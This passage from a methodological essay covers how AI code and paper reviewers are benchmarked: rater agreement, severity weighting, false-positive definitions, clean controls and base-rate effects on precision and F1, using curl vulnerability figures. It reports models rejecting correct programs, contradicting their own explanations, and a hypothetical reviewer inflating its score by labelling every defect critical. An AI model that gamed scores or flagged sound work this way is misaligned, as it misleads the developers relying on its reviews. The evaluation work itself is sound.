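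Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.067 between experts who agreed on about 93% of their labels, almost all of which were "correct". Small samples also make kappa imprecise. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a second set of severity labels matched the first on 72% of 18 defects, for a kappa of 0.458 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.008 to 0.811. A sample of 40 is better but still small.

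Ordinary kappa penalizes a confusion between critical and high as much as one between critical and low. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) uses it for severity ratings of website problems because the levels are ordered. Even so, the severity ratings varied more than judgements about whether a problem was present.

Merging levels does not always raise agreement. In *TADDLE* (2026), annotators rated the quality of peer reviews on a five-point scale with a weighted kappa of 0.73, and 96.7% of their ratings were within one point of each other. When the scale was reduced to two levels, unweighted kappa was 0.64. Part of the difference comes from the switch to unweighted kappa, but ratings one point apart also become full disagreements when they fall on opposite sides of the cut.

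The results for CRBugBench support two severity levels better than four. Kumar and colleagues use four levels in their code-review test, counting a critical finding as 4, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. If raters often disagree on whether a bug is critical or high, its weight can double or halve depending on who labels it.

### Severity-weighted recall

Severity-weighted recall gives more credit for finding more harmful defects:

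weighted recall = total weight of the defects found ÷ total weight of all known defects.

Severity-weighted recall is the same as ordinary recall if every defect has a weight of 1. If a test contains 5 critical defects with a weight of 5 each and 15 minor defects with a weight of 1 each, the total weight is 5 × 5 + 15 = 40.

| Reviewer | Critical defects found | Minor defects found | Recall | Weighted recall |
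|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 5 | 11 of 15 | 13/20 = 65% | 21/40 = 52.5% |
| B | 4 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 10/20 = 50% | 26/40 = 65% |

Reviewer A finds more defects, but B scores higher once the weights are applied. This ranking depends on both the weights and the severity labels. The two reviewers tie when a critical defect counts 2.5 times as much as a minor one, and A would lead again, 66% to 56%, if a second rater relabeled as minor two of the critical defects that only B had found. A benchmark should therefore publish recall for each severity level so that readers can apply their own weights.

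Kumar and colleagues report a similar reversal. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher F1 than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.365 against 0.343), but Sonnet had the higher severity-weighted F1 (0.543 against 0.485). This is only an illustration, given the problems with that test described in an earlier section. F1 includes precision, where Sonnet was better, so the reversal does not show that Sonnet found more of the critical bugs.

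Weighting defects by severity will raise some reviewers' scores more than others'. On CR-Bench-v2, where a model assigned the severity labels, Pereira and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 with self-review detected 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium ones. GPT-5-mini had a similar gap, but two open models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, showed no clear difference. For scientific papers, *PRISM* (2026) reports that Reviewer2, the system with the highest recall, found 64% of critical flaws and 47% of minor ones, compared with 31% and 25% for human reviewers.

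The weights should measure harm. If an experimenter used the levels from Zubeldia and colleagues as weights, a reviewer would get the most credit for finding the errors that are easiest to see, and the division by zero would count no more than the typo. The weights also should not come from the reviewer's own wording, because a reviewer could then raise its score by calling every defect critical.

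### The cost of a false "critical"

False alarms also differ in how much disruption they cause. A programmer can dismiss a mistaken remark about style in seconds, but a false report of a critical security hole may delay a release while someone investigates. Because a false alarm has no entry in the answer key, and so no harm label, the experimenter can weight it only by the severity the reviewer claimed.

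Suppose two reviewers each make four false comments on a sound program. One makes four style remarks, and the other makes three style remarks and one claim of a critical bug. If all false comments count equally, both reviewers get a penalty of 4. If a claim of a critical bug counts five times as much as a style remark, the first reviewer's penalty is still 4, but the second's is 8.

How often reviewers raise false critical alarms depends on what counts as false. *PRISM* counted flaws that reviewers had invented, and all of them were minor. Jin found that AI reviewers often treated their concerns about accepted papers as decisive reasons to reject, but those concerns included real weaknesses that the area chair had considered acceptable. On this evidence, AI reviewers of papers are more likely to exaggerate a real weakness than to invent a fatal one.

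To measure exaggeration, an experimenter has to compare the claimed severity with the label in the answer key. To allow for disagreement about labels, Jin lets the lower levels (major, moderate and minor) differ by one step, but a "fatal" label must match exactly. Jin also reports a "false decisive rate", the share of a system's concerns about accepted papers that the system marks as decisive. A system can lower this rate just by adding minor comments, so Jin also calculates it for each system's most severe concerns alone, because authors are most likely to act on those.

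## Counting false alarms on sound work

A test set made only of defective items cannot provide an item-level false-positive rate, because it has no sound items for the reviewer to flag. Every flag falls on a defective item, so any reviewer that flags anything has 100% item-level precision. A reviewer that flagged every item without reading it would also have perfect recall and F1. An experimenter can still check individual comments for false claims, which Litvak's study did not do, but the result would not show how often the reviewer objects to sound work.

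A test set made only of sound items can measure false alarms but not missed defects. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models correct programs and measured how many they accepted. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% with a simple prompt and 85.4% when instructed to describe the required and actual behaviour separately and then compare them. A model that accepted every program would have scored 100%, so without buggy programs the experiment can't show whether the second prompt also let more bugs through.

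### Clean controls and matched pairs

A test that includes enough clean controls alongside the defective items can measure both recall and the false-positive rate. *Sphinx* (2026) has 450 buggy and 50 bug-free pull requests for each of five programming languages, and the right response to a bug-free one is "No comment". If a reviewer commented on 5 of the 50 in one language, its false-positive rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%. Some reviewers in the backtest study flagged none of 48 controls, but a reviewer with that result could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 7%.

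The controls also have to resemble the defective items. If the defective programs were longer, a reviewer could score well by flagging long programs. *SWR-Bench* has 500 pull requests that needed changes and 500 clean ones, sampled so that the two groups are similar in size. They average 6.3 and 6.9 changed files and 124 and 113 added lines, respectively. This kind of matching only covers properties that someone thought to measure, whereas the two items in a matched pair differ only in the defect.

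Pairs also show how much of a reviewer's recall depends on the defect. Suppose a reviewer judges both versions of 100 programs, in separate sessions so that it can't compare them:

| | Clean version flagged | Clean version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Defective version flagged | 30 | 40 |
| Defective version passed | 5 | 25 |

Recall is 70% and the false-positive rate is 35%. In 30 of the 100 pairs, the reviewer flagged both versions, so its verdict on the defective one isn't evidence that it noticed the defect. It flagged only the defective version in 40 pairs and only the sound version in 5, and these pairs account for the entire 35-point gap between the two rates, (40 − 5) ÷ 100.

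A good control contains the safeguards that a careful author would write, because reviewers often mistake them for faults. In the backtest study by Ulesov and colleagues, a reviewer wrongly reported unrealistic trading costs and cited the line that set a realistic cost. Controls without such lines would understate how often a reviewer raises false alarms on careful work. The defective version should have the same safeguards, apart from any that the planted defect removes or breaks. Otherwise a reviewer could identify the clean version by looking for safeguards.

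### Three meanings of "false-positive rate"

Papers use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of clean items that a reviewer flags, the share of its flags that are wrong, or the average number of false comments per item. Suppose three reviewers read ten programs with three planted defects each and ten clean programs. Each planted defect that a reviewer finds gets one comment, and all other comments are false.

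| Reviewer | Defects found | False comments | Clean programs flagged | Share of comments that are wrong | False comments per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | 2/10 = 20% | 20/32 = 62.5% | 20/20 = 1.0 |
| B | 24 | 16 | 6/10 = 60% | 16/40 = 40% | 16/20 = 0.8 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 5/10 = 50% | 8/16 = 50% | 8/20 = 0.4 |

Each reviewer is best on a different measure of false alarms. A flags the fewest clean programs, only two, but makes many complaints about each. B flags six clean programs, but the smallest share of its comments is false because it finds so many real defects. C makes the fewest false comments, half as many as B, but they are a larger share of its comments because its reviews are short.

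Real reviewers can also rank differently on precision and on false comments per pull request. On SWR-Bench, the review tool PR-Review, running on DeepSeek-R1, had a precision of 14.6% and made 1.41 false comments per pull request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple prompt had a lower precision, 9.9%, but made fewer false comments, 1.22 per pull request. *SWR-Bench* describes low precision as a sign of a "high false positive rate" and also cites the number of false comments per pull request. Neither figure is the share of the 500 clean pull requests that drew a comment.

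A team that wants to block changes automatically needs to know how many clean items a reviewer flags. The number of false comments per item is a better guide to how much people will have to read, and programmers can use the share of comments that are wrong to judge how far to trust each one. All of these figures should be reported with recall. Kwon (2026) notes in *We Fixed the Scorer First* that a review system can raise its precision by discarding the comments most likely to be wrong, and that precision doesn't measure how many real defects the system misses as a result.

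### Correct programs that models rejected

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen added the buggy programs that their earlier experiment lacked. They used more than 700 Python tasks from HumanEval and two similar sets, MBPP and QuixBugs, each task with a correct and a buggy program. They gave five models the task description and one of the programs, and had them classify the code as meeting the requirement or not, without being able to run it.

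Each model received three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for a short explanation. The third told the model to explain any "no" and then correct the code.

These are GPT-4o's results on MBPP, with Jin and Chen's labels converted so that the defect is the positive class:

| Prompt | Buggy programs accepted (misses) | Correct programs rejected (false alarms) | False-positive rate |
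|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 19 | 184 | 35.9% |
| Verdict and explanation | 0 | about 380 | 74.1% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | about 0 | 451 | 87.9% |

The published percentages imply about 513 programs of each kind. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation eliminated its 19 misses but added about 196 false alarms, or roughly ten for each extra bug caught. Asking for a fix as well added about 70 more false alarms, when there were no misses left to prevent. The share of its rejections that were wrong rose from 27% with the first prompt to 43% with the second and 47% with the third.

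Some of the other models reacted less strongly. The table gives their error rates on MBPP for the three prompts, in the same order.

| Model | Buggy programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3%, 11.1%, 7.7% | 34.7%, 35.1%, 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6%, 6.9%, 5.4% | 58.5%, 55.7%, 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6%, 0.4%, 1.9% | 74.7%, 91.9%, 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 5.3%, 7.1%, 4.3% | 60.9%, 47.8%, 74.3% |

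Asking for an explanation made Llama much stricter but Mistral more lenient. The prompt that also asked for a fix produced a higher false-positive rate than the verdict-only prompt for all five models on all three sets. Some of the smaller increases may be noise, since the rates changed when Jin and Chen used the same prompt in a later experiment. On HumanEval, Gemini's rate fell from 34.1% to 25.0%, about the same as with the verdict-only prompt, while Claude's rose from 36.0% to 46.0%.

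The third prompt asks for the verdict first, so the model's explanation can't have influenced it. The prompt's wording may have, since both later steps apply only if the answer is "no". Jin and Chen acknowledge that a longer prompt may imply a stricter standard. Llama's results with the second prompt also seem to reflect mostly a lower threshold for rejection, since its sensitivity on MBPP (d', calculated from the rates in the table) rose only from about 1.1 to 1.3.

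Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by the main reason given. Four reasons account for 87% of them:

- Faulty logic (48.2%): the model claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without giving an input on which it would fail.
- An added requirement (14.1%): the model faulted the code for not doing something that the task had never asked for.
- A boundary error (13.2%): the model reported an off-by-one mistake, or a similar one, that was not there.
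- A misread specification (11.7%): the model misunderstood or overlooked part of the task.

Complaints about speed and style were rare. GPT-4o, used as a judge, found 61 cases in which its own verdict contradicted its explanation. In 93% of them, it had rejected a program that the explanation described as correct.

Gaps in a reviewer's knowledge can also cause false alarms. In Song's test, reviewers sometimes complained that a feature or tool did not exist, possibly because it was missing from their training data. A keyword search found 136 such complaints among 1,995 comments that matched no planted error, although Song did not validate the search.

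Some of the rejections in Jin and Chen's test may have been justified. They assume the reference solution is correct but concede that a task description may allow more than one reading. With the verdict-only prompt, all five models rejected more correct programs on MBPP than on HumanEval. Ambiguity may explain part of the difference, because MBPP descriptions are usually a single sentence, while HumanEval descriptions often include worked examples.

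### Real defects in "clean" work

If a clean control contains a natural defect that isn't on the list, a reviewer's correct comment about it counts as a false alarm, which can raise all three measures described above. Both versions in a matched pair usually contain the natural defect, so it affects the false-positive rate more than the gap between recall and the false-positive rate.

Careful screening reduces the problem. *SWR-Bench* had a model read each pull request's review discussion three times and kept as clean candidates only the pull requests where the model never found a requested change. It then removed those with bugs discovered after the merge, using an algorithm that traces later fixes back to the code that needed them. Two annotators checked each remaining candidate. *SWR-Bench* counts any comment on a clean pull request as false, though it acknowledges that the tracing algorithm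 can miss bugs. Song's test has no such screening. Its answer key lists only the five errors planted in each item, and Song did not check by hand whether other comments were correct.

Expert labels can also miss many real issues. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated attempts to list the issues in 50 pull requests. Each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign that the list was nearing completion. Review tools also raised 41 groups of concerns that were not on the list, each reported by at least three tools. The repeated passes alone show that the list was incomplete. Agreement between tools is weak evidence, because models can share a mistake, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell review tools. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar criticism of benchmarks that use the original human review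 comments as the answer key.

#### Adjudicating each flag

The most direct remedy is to check every comment that matches no known defect, or a random sample if there are too many. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) took up to 300 reports from each tool on each project and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, judge all 6,442 of these reports. The paper correctly calls the resulting share of wrong reports a false discovery rate.

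A model that judges a reviewer's claims may accept false ones that sound plausible, which makes the reviewer look more precise than it is. *Refute-or-Promote* describes an extreme case, in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to refute the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security hole. A single practical test showed that the hole did not exist.

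Kwon tested an adjudicator for leniency by mixing fabricated claims with real ones. The adjudicator rejected all 12 fabricated claims and kept 11 of 12 real ones. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a fairly high error rate. Human scoring needs checking too, since Kwon's first scores, assigned by hand, recorded six claims in four empty reviews.

Even a perfect adjudicator sees only the defects that some reviewer reported. If the experimenter adds those to the answer key, it still lacks the defects that every reviewer missed, so measured recall will be too high. A new reviewer is at a disadvantage unless someone adjudicates its comments too, because the key was built from other reviewers' findings.

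#### Running tests

Tests can settle many claims about what a program does without relying on anyone's opinion, but a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found a few cases in which a model had correctly rejected a faulty function that passed every test. The Verilog module that all 12 of Mahmud's reviewers rejected is a similar case. If tests alone decide which items are clean, correct rejections like these are counted as false alarms, which makes the false-positive rate too high. Tests are also little help in judging complaints that the code is insecure or hard to maintain.

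Jin and Chen used tests to correct the reviewers' verdicts. When a model rejected a program and supplied a fix, their filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. It overturned the rejection if only the original passed, or if both passed and behaved alike, and upheld it if only the fix passed. If both failed, the filter returned to the benchmark's own tests and could have the model judge again up to twice.

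With the filter, GPT-4o's false-positive rate on MBPP fell from 88.7% to 40.0%, while its miss rate rose only from 0.0% to 0.4%. The improvement is partly due to the filter using the same tests that come with the benchmark's reference solutions. A team reviewing new code may not have such complete tests. On QuixBugs, which has weaker tests, the filter let a few more bugs through.

#### An "ambiguous" class

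An experimenter can also classify comments as ambiguous when nobody can confirm or refute them. Suppose a reviewer makes 30 comments, of which 12 are correct, 8 are false and 10 are ambiguous. Leaving out the ambiguous comments gives a false discovery proportion of 8/20, or 40%. The true figure could be from 8/30 (27%), if they are all correct, to 18/30 (60%), if they are all false.

Leaving out ambiguous comments favours reviewers whose comments are vague, since a vague comment is hard to refute. Publishing the whole range of precision estimates, along with the number of ambiguous comments, is safer. If two reviewers' ranges overlap, the test hasn't shown which is more precise.

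#### Using developers' responses

Zhang and colleagues count a review comment as useful if the developer then addressed the problem and as a false positive if not, so they don't need an answer key. This gives them data on about 500,000 pull requests, but more than half show no human activity after the review. The default filters, which require some human response, keep 41% of the data. A developer may also ignore a valid comment because the problem can wait, and the comment is then counted as a false positive.

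To check the method, experts assessed 150 comments without seeing how developers had responded, and judged 61% of them to be about real issues. Across 11 tools, precision based on developers' actions correlated fairly well with the experts' assessments (0.69), which supports using developers' actions to rank tools by precision. However, a comment that developers ignored may still be correct, and the method can't measure how many defects both the tool and the developer missed.

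### Valid but trivial comments

A reviewer may correctly point out an unclear variable name or a typo that isn't the planted defect. Such a comment is neither a hit nor false. Suppose a reviewer makes 20 comments: 4 hits, 10 valid but trivial remarks and 6 false claims. Its precision is 20% if the trivial remarks count as false, 40% if the experimenter leaves them out, and 70% if they count as useful. The reviewer has found the same planted defects in all three cases.

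The two versions of CR-Bench handle these comments differently. In the first, Pereira and colleagues class "insignificant" comments as noise, along with factually wrong ones. In the second, they count style improvements as valid suggestions, which raise the usefulness rate. A reviewer can have a high usefulness rate while finding few defects, as Gemini Code Assist did.

Trivial remarks are common in human reviews too. In the unfiltered data for SWR-Bench, fewer than 15% of the changes human reviewers requested affected what the program did. The annotators dropped pull requests whose only requested changes concerned formatting or documentation, to focus the benchmark on more serious problems. But if a tool makes a correct remark about documentation on a clean pull request, the remark still counts as a false alarm.

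Zhang and colleagues' method may have the opposite bias. A developer can fix a typo in seconds but may put off a difficult design problem, so a tool that reports typos could score higher than one that reports the design problem. Zhang and colleagues recognise that developers might favour easy suggestions. The experts' assessments only partly address this, because a comment about a typo can also describe a real issue.

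Experimenters need to count trivial comments as a separate class and report the number per item alongside hits and false alarms. They also need to decide in advance whether a trivial comment alone makes a clean control count as a false positive. If a reviewer comments on nine of ten clean programs but claims a defect in only two, its false-positive rate is 90% if trivial comments count and 20% if they don't.

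## How the share of defective items changes precision and F1

Precision and F1 both depend on the base rate, the share of items that are defective, so they can change a great deal even if the reviewer's behaviour stays the same. One prompt can therefore have a higher F1 than another on a benchmark where half the items are defective, but a lower F1 on ordinary work, where defects are usually rarer.

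### The formulas

Let *p* be the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate (not to be confused with F1). A set of *N* items has *pN* defective items and (1 − *p*)*N* sound ones, so the reviewer produces:

- *pRN* hits
- *p*(1 − *R*)*N* misses
- (1 − *p*)*FN* false alarms

Precision is hits ÷ (hits + false alarms). *N* cancels, which leaves

precision = *pR* ÷ (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

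F1 is 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). In the denominator, 2*pR* + *p*(1 − *R*) simplifies to *p*(1 + *R*), so

F1 = 2*pR* ÷ (*p*(1 + *R*) + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When every item is defective, *p* is 1 and *F* drops out of both formulas. F1 becomes 2*R* ÷ (1 + *R*), which rises with recall alone, so a reviewer that flags everything scores 100%. At other values of *p*, that reviewer's F1 is 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*), which is 86% when three-quarters of the items are defective, 67% when half are and 10% when one in twenty is.

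### A neutral and an adversarial prompt

Suppose a reviewer has a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 with a neutral prompt, and an adversarial prompt raises recall to 0.85 and the false-positive rate to 0.20.

| Base rate | Precision, neutral | Precision, adversarial | F1, neutral | F1, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 75% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
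| 50% | 93.3% | 81.0% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 77.8% | 51.5% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 60.9% | 32.1% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 42.4% | 18.3% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 12.4% | 4.1% | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The adversarial prompt has the higher F1 when half the items are defective, but a much lower F1 than the other prompt when 5% are. In a set of 2,000 items with 1,000 defective, it adds 150 hits and 150 false alarms. With 100 defective, it adds 15 hits and 285 false alarms, or 19 false alarms for each extra hit.

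To find where the order reverses, set the two F1 formulas equal, with *n* for neutral and *a* for adversarial. After cross-multiplying and cancelling, this gives

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = (*R*ₙ*F*ₐ − *R*ₐ*F*ₙ) ÷ (*R*ₐ − *R*ₙ).

The right-hand side is (0.70 × 0.20 − 0.85 × 0.05) ÷ 0.15 = 0.65, so *p* is 0.65 ÷ 1.65, or about 39%. Both prompts have an F1 of 0.79 at that base rate. The ranking can reverse only if the adversarial prompt has higher recall but a lower ratio of recall to false-positive rate. If both were higher, it would have the higher F1 at every base rate.

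Precision never reverses in this way. Dividing the share of flags that are right by the share that are wrong gives

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × (*R* ÷ *F*).

*R* ÷ *F* is 14 for the neutral prompt and 4.25 for the adversarial one, so the neutral prompt is more precise at every base rate between 0 and 100%. The F1 ranking reverses as the share of defective items rises, because F1 also depends on recall. When most items are defective, there are few sound items to flag, so both prompts have high precision and the one with higher recall has the higher F1.

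The same equation converts a published precision to another base rate without knowing *R* or *F*. When 50% of items are defective, the neutral prompt gives 14 correct flags for each wrong one. Lowering the share to 5% divides that ratio, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), by 19, which leaves 0.74 correct flags for each wrong one, or a precision of 42.4%. The conversion doesn't work for a test set with no sound items, because such a set can't produce item-level false alarms.

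### Chip reviewers at lower base rates

Mahmud gives both error rates for each reviewer of Verilog modules, so anyone can recalculate precision for a different mix of buggy and correct designs. These are the results for four of them:

| Reviewer | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 50% | Precision at 5% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
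| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% | 88.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 76.9% | 14.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 62.6% | 8.1% | 1.7% |

Only the 50% column describes the actual benchmark. The other columns are projections that hold only if the reviewers behave the same way on a set with fewer bugs. With bugs in 5% of items, more than nine in ten of GPT-4.1's flags would be wrong, although it misses hardly any bugs.

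Uncertainty about the false-positive rate also has a larger effect on precision when the base rate is low. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 2 of 114 correct modules, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 6.2%. If its measured recall is accurate, those limits correspond to a precision between 94% and nearly 100% at a base rate of 50%, but between 45% and 96% at a base rate of 5%. A benchmark with about 100 correct modules therefore gives only a rough estimate of precision on mostly sound work, even for a reviewer that appears excellent.

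### When more catches are worth more false alarms

F1 is a poor guide to which prompt to use, because it takes no account of what catches and false alarms are worth to the people using the reviewer. Let *V* be the value of catching a defect and *C* the cost of a false alarm. For each item reviewed, the adversarial prompt adds an average of *p* × (extra *R*) catches and (1 − *p*) × (extra *F*) false alarms. It pays when the first is worth more than the second costs:

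*p* × (extra *R*) × *V* > (1 − *p*) × (extra *F*) × *C*.

Rearranged, the rule is

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > (extra *F* ÷ extra *R*) × (*C* ÷ *V*).

In the example, the prompt adds 0.15 to both rates, so extra *F* ÷ extra *R* is 1. If a catch is worth ten false alarms, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) must exceed 1/10, which means a base rate above 1/11, or about 9%. If a catch is worth one false alarm, the threshold is 50%. At a base rate of 5%, the adversarial prompt is a net gain only if a catch is worth more than 19 false alarms.

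If a catch is worth ten false alarms, F1 and the cost rule disagree at every base rate between 9% and 39%. F1 favours the neutral prompt in that range because it gives catches a different weight relative to false alarms. Converting a miss into a hit adds 2 to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, while a false alarm adds 1 to the denominator only. A reviewer with an F1 of *f* therefore keeps the same score if it gains one catch and (2 − *f*) ÷ *f* false alarms. That is about 1.5 false alarms per catch at an F1 of 0.79, where the two prompts tie, and 3 at 0.50, so the weight depends on how well the reviewer is already doing, which few teams would choose.

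Ulesov and colleagues instead weight false alarms explicitly, scoring their backtest reviewers by *R* − λ*F* with λ at 0.25, 1 and 2. This is equivalent to the cost rule with λ = ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (*C* ÷ *V*). If a catch is worth ten false alarms, the three settings correspond to base rates of about 29%, 9% and 5%.

In their results, the ranking of two models changes with the share of flawed items. With the prompt that listed the flaws and warned about clean backtests, GPT-4.1 mini caught all 48 flaws but flagged 8 clean backtests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 42 flaws and flagged no clean backtests. GPT-4.1 mini scores higher when λ is 0.25 (0.96 to 0.88) but lower when λ is 1 (0.83 to 0.88). The order changes at λ = 0.75, which corresponds to a base rate of about 12% if a catch is worth ten false alarms. On F1, it changes at a base rate of about 54%, just above the benchmark's 50%,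 so a slightly higher share of flawed items would have changed which model ranked first. These thresholds are imprecise because the models differ by only six catches and eight false alarms.

Weighing catches against false alarms can also rule out a prompt that appears to eliminate misses. In Jin and Chen's test, asking GPT-4o to explain its verdicts raised the false-positive rate about 10.3 times as much as it raised recall. Even if a catch is worth ten false alarms, asking for an explanation is worthwhile only when more than half the programs are buggy. When 5% are buggy, it would add about 196 false alarms for each extra catch.

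The rule assumes that the hundredth false alarm does as much harm as the first and that people keep reading the flags. Mahmud points out that engineers who get too many false alarms start to ignore the warnings. Any hits they ignore have no value, so the real threshold is higher than the formula gives.

### Several defects in one item

Comment-level scoring needs another formula, because an item can have several defects and there are no correct passes to count. Let *m* be the average number of known defects per item, counting clean items as zero, and *v* the average number of false comments per item. With one comment per detected defect, the reviewer averages *Rm* hits per item, so

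precision = *Rm* ÷ (*Rm* + *v*)

F1 = 2*Rm* ÷ (*m*(1 + *R*) + *v*).

For a reviewer with a recall of 0.6 that makes one false comment per item, the results are:

| Defects per item | Hits per item | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 3.48 | 78% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 38% | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 15% | 0.24 |

The figure of 5.8 comes from Qodo's 580 issues in 100 pull requests. The figure of 0.3 could describe a project where three in ten changes contain one defect each. The reviewer is equally good in all three rows, but most of its comments are right in the first row and wrong in the last.

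The number of known defects also depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for them. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* traces three public benchmarks, by Greptile, Augment and Martian, to one collection of 50 pull requests. Greptile's answer key has one bug per pull request, while Martian's has 173 expected comments, about 3.5 per pull request. A longer key raises *m*, and it lowers *v* because some comments that matched nothing in the short key match something in the long one. Both changes raise precision, even if the reviewer makes the same comments.

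The formula gives a worst case for Litvak's test, which had ten planted errors per paper and no check on the unmatched comments. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort made 512 comments and caught 71 errors, while Reviewer3 made 125 comments and caught 30. If each catch took one comment and every other comment was false, GPT-5.5 made 44.1 false comments per paper and Reviewer3 made 9.5. Their precision would be 14% and 24%, and Reviewer3 would have the higher F1 (0.27 against 0.23) despite catching fewer than half as many errors. GPT-5.5 would have the higher F1 only in papers with more than about 16 planted errors. Many of the unmatched comments were probably correct, which would make these figures too low, so ranking the two systems on anything except recall would require checking those comments.

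The cost rule has a comment-level version too. A reviewer that finds more defects but makes more false comments is worth using when

*m* > (extra *v* ÷ extra *R*) × (*C* ÷ *V*).

In the same worst case, if catching one error makes up for ten false comments, GPT-5.5's longer reviews would be worthwhile on papers with more than about eight errors.

### Base rates in the benchmarks

In the table, "defective" means that the item contains a defect in the answer key.

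| Benchmark | Items | Share defective | Known defects per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtests (Ulesov and colleagues) | 96 backtests | 50% | 0.5 |
| RTLReviewBench (Mahmud) | 228 modules | 50% | 0.5 |
| SWR-Bench | 1,000 pull requests | 50% | varies |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions | 52–76%, by problem set | first error only |
| Paper errors (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 120 copies of papers | 75% | 3.0 |
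| Sphinx | 500 pull requests per language | 90% | varies |
| CR-Bench-v2 (Pereira and colleagues) | 174 pull requests | 100% | 1 |
| Psychology papers (Litvak) | 10 papers | 100% | 10 |
| Injected issues (Qodo) | 100 pull requests | 100% | 5.8 |

In every benchmark in the table, the share of defective items is above 39%, the point at which the example's F1 ranking reverses, so the adversarial prompt would have the higher item-level F1 on all of them. On a set that is 75% defective, flagging every item gives an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the neutral prompt. Flagging every item gives a higher F1 than the neutral prompt once the share of defective items passes about 68%, and a higher F1 than the adversarial prompt once it passes about 81%.

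A high base rate has a practical advantage because most of the items then help to measure recall, and defects take a lot of work to plant and check. It does no harm if the benchmark reports recall and the false-positive rate separately. Zubeldia and colleagues report detection and false flags separately, but their false-flag rate is a share of the flags, so it still depends on how many natural defects the "clean" papers contain.

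The true base rates are probably higher than those in the table, since unlisted natural defects can occur in any item.

### Base rates in the field

For a model that reviews code, the base rate in real use is the share of changes that contain a defect. This share is hard to measure reliably because someone would have to find all the defects. Martian records how developers respond to review bots on public pull requests, but Qodo notes that these data don't include a count of all the bugs, which true recall would require. Without that count, the data can't give a base rate either.

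Figures from curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, allow a rough estimate of the number of defects per commit. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, its lead developer writes that the project merged more than 300 commits in a little over three weeks, with a little over 200 bug fixes. If curl introduces bugs about as fast as it fixes them, that is about 0.7 bugs per commit. The project also confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to mid-November, when it averaged about 11 commits a day, which is about 0.02 vulnerabilities per commit. Neither figure is a measured base rate, because many of the bugs and vulnerabilities are old and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. But the estimate is about thirty times higher if all bugs count as defects than if only vulnerabilities do. The reviewer with a recall of 0.6 and one false comment per change would have a precision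 of about 29% at the higher rate and 1% at the lower.

A project's confirmed rate, the share of reported vulnerabilities that turn out to be real, is easier to find than the base rate, the share of code that is defective. But the confirmed rate measures the precision of the people and programs sending the reports, and the same precision can correspond to different base rates. If a reviewer's flags were right only 5% of the time, the base rate would be about 0.4% with the example's neutral prompt and 1.2% with the adversarial one. One can't work back from the confirmed rate to the base rate without knowing how the reports were produced.

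Confirmed rates also change quickly. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that AI-generated submissions had driven curl's confirmed rate below 5% before the project closed its bug bounty programme. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the rate had recovered to about 15–16%, at or above its level before the surge in AI reports, even though almost every report now involved AI and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

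In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security holes, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found no bug in the other four. The scanner's precision was 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for bugs of any kind. Curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it would confirm a smaller share of reports of the same quality.

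The share of candidates that a team's internal checks reject may differ from the share that were wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidate defects before reporting any of them. Its agents made most of those decisions, and they unanimously rejected at least one candidate that later received an official vulnerability number.

A confirmed rate gives a base rate when the reports are the items under review. If a model has to pick out the false reports, each false report is a defective item, so a confirmed rate below 5% means a base rate above 95%. A model that rejected every report without reading it would then have an F1 above 0.97.

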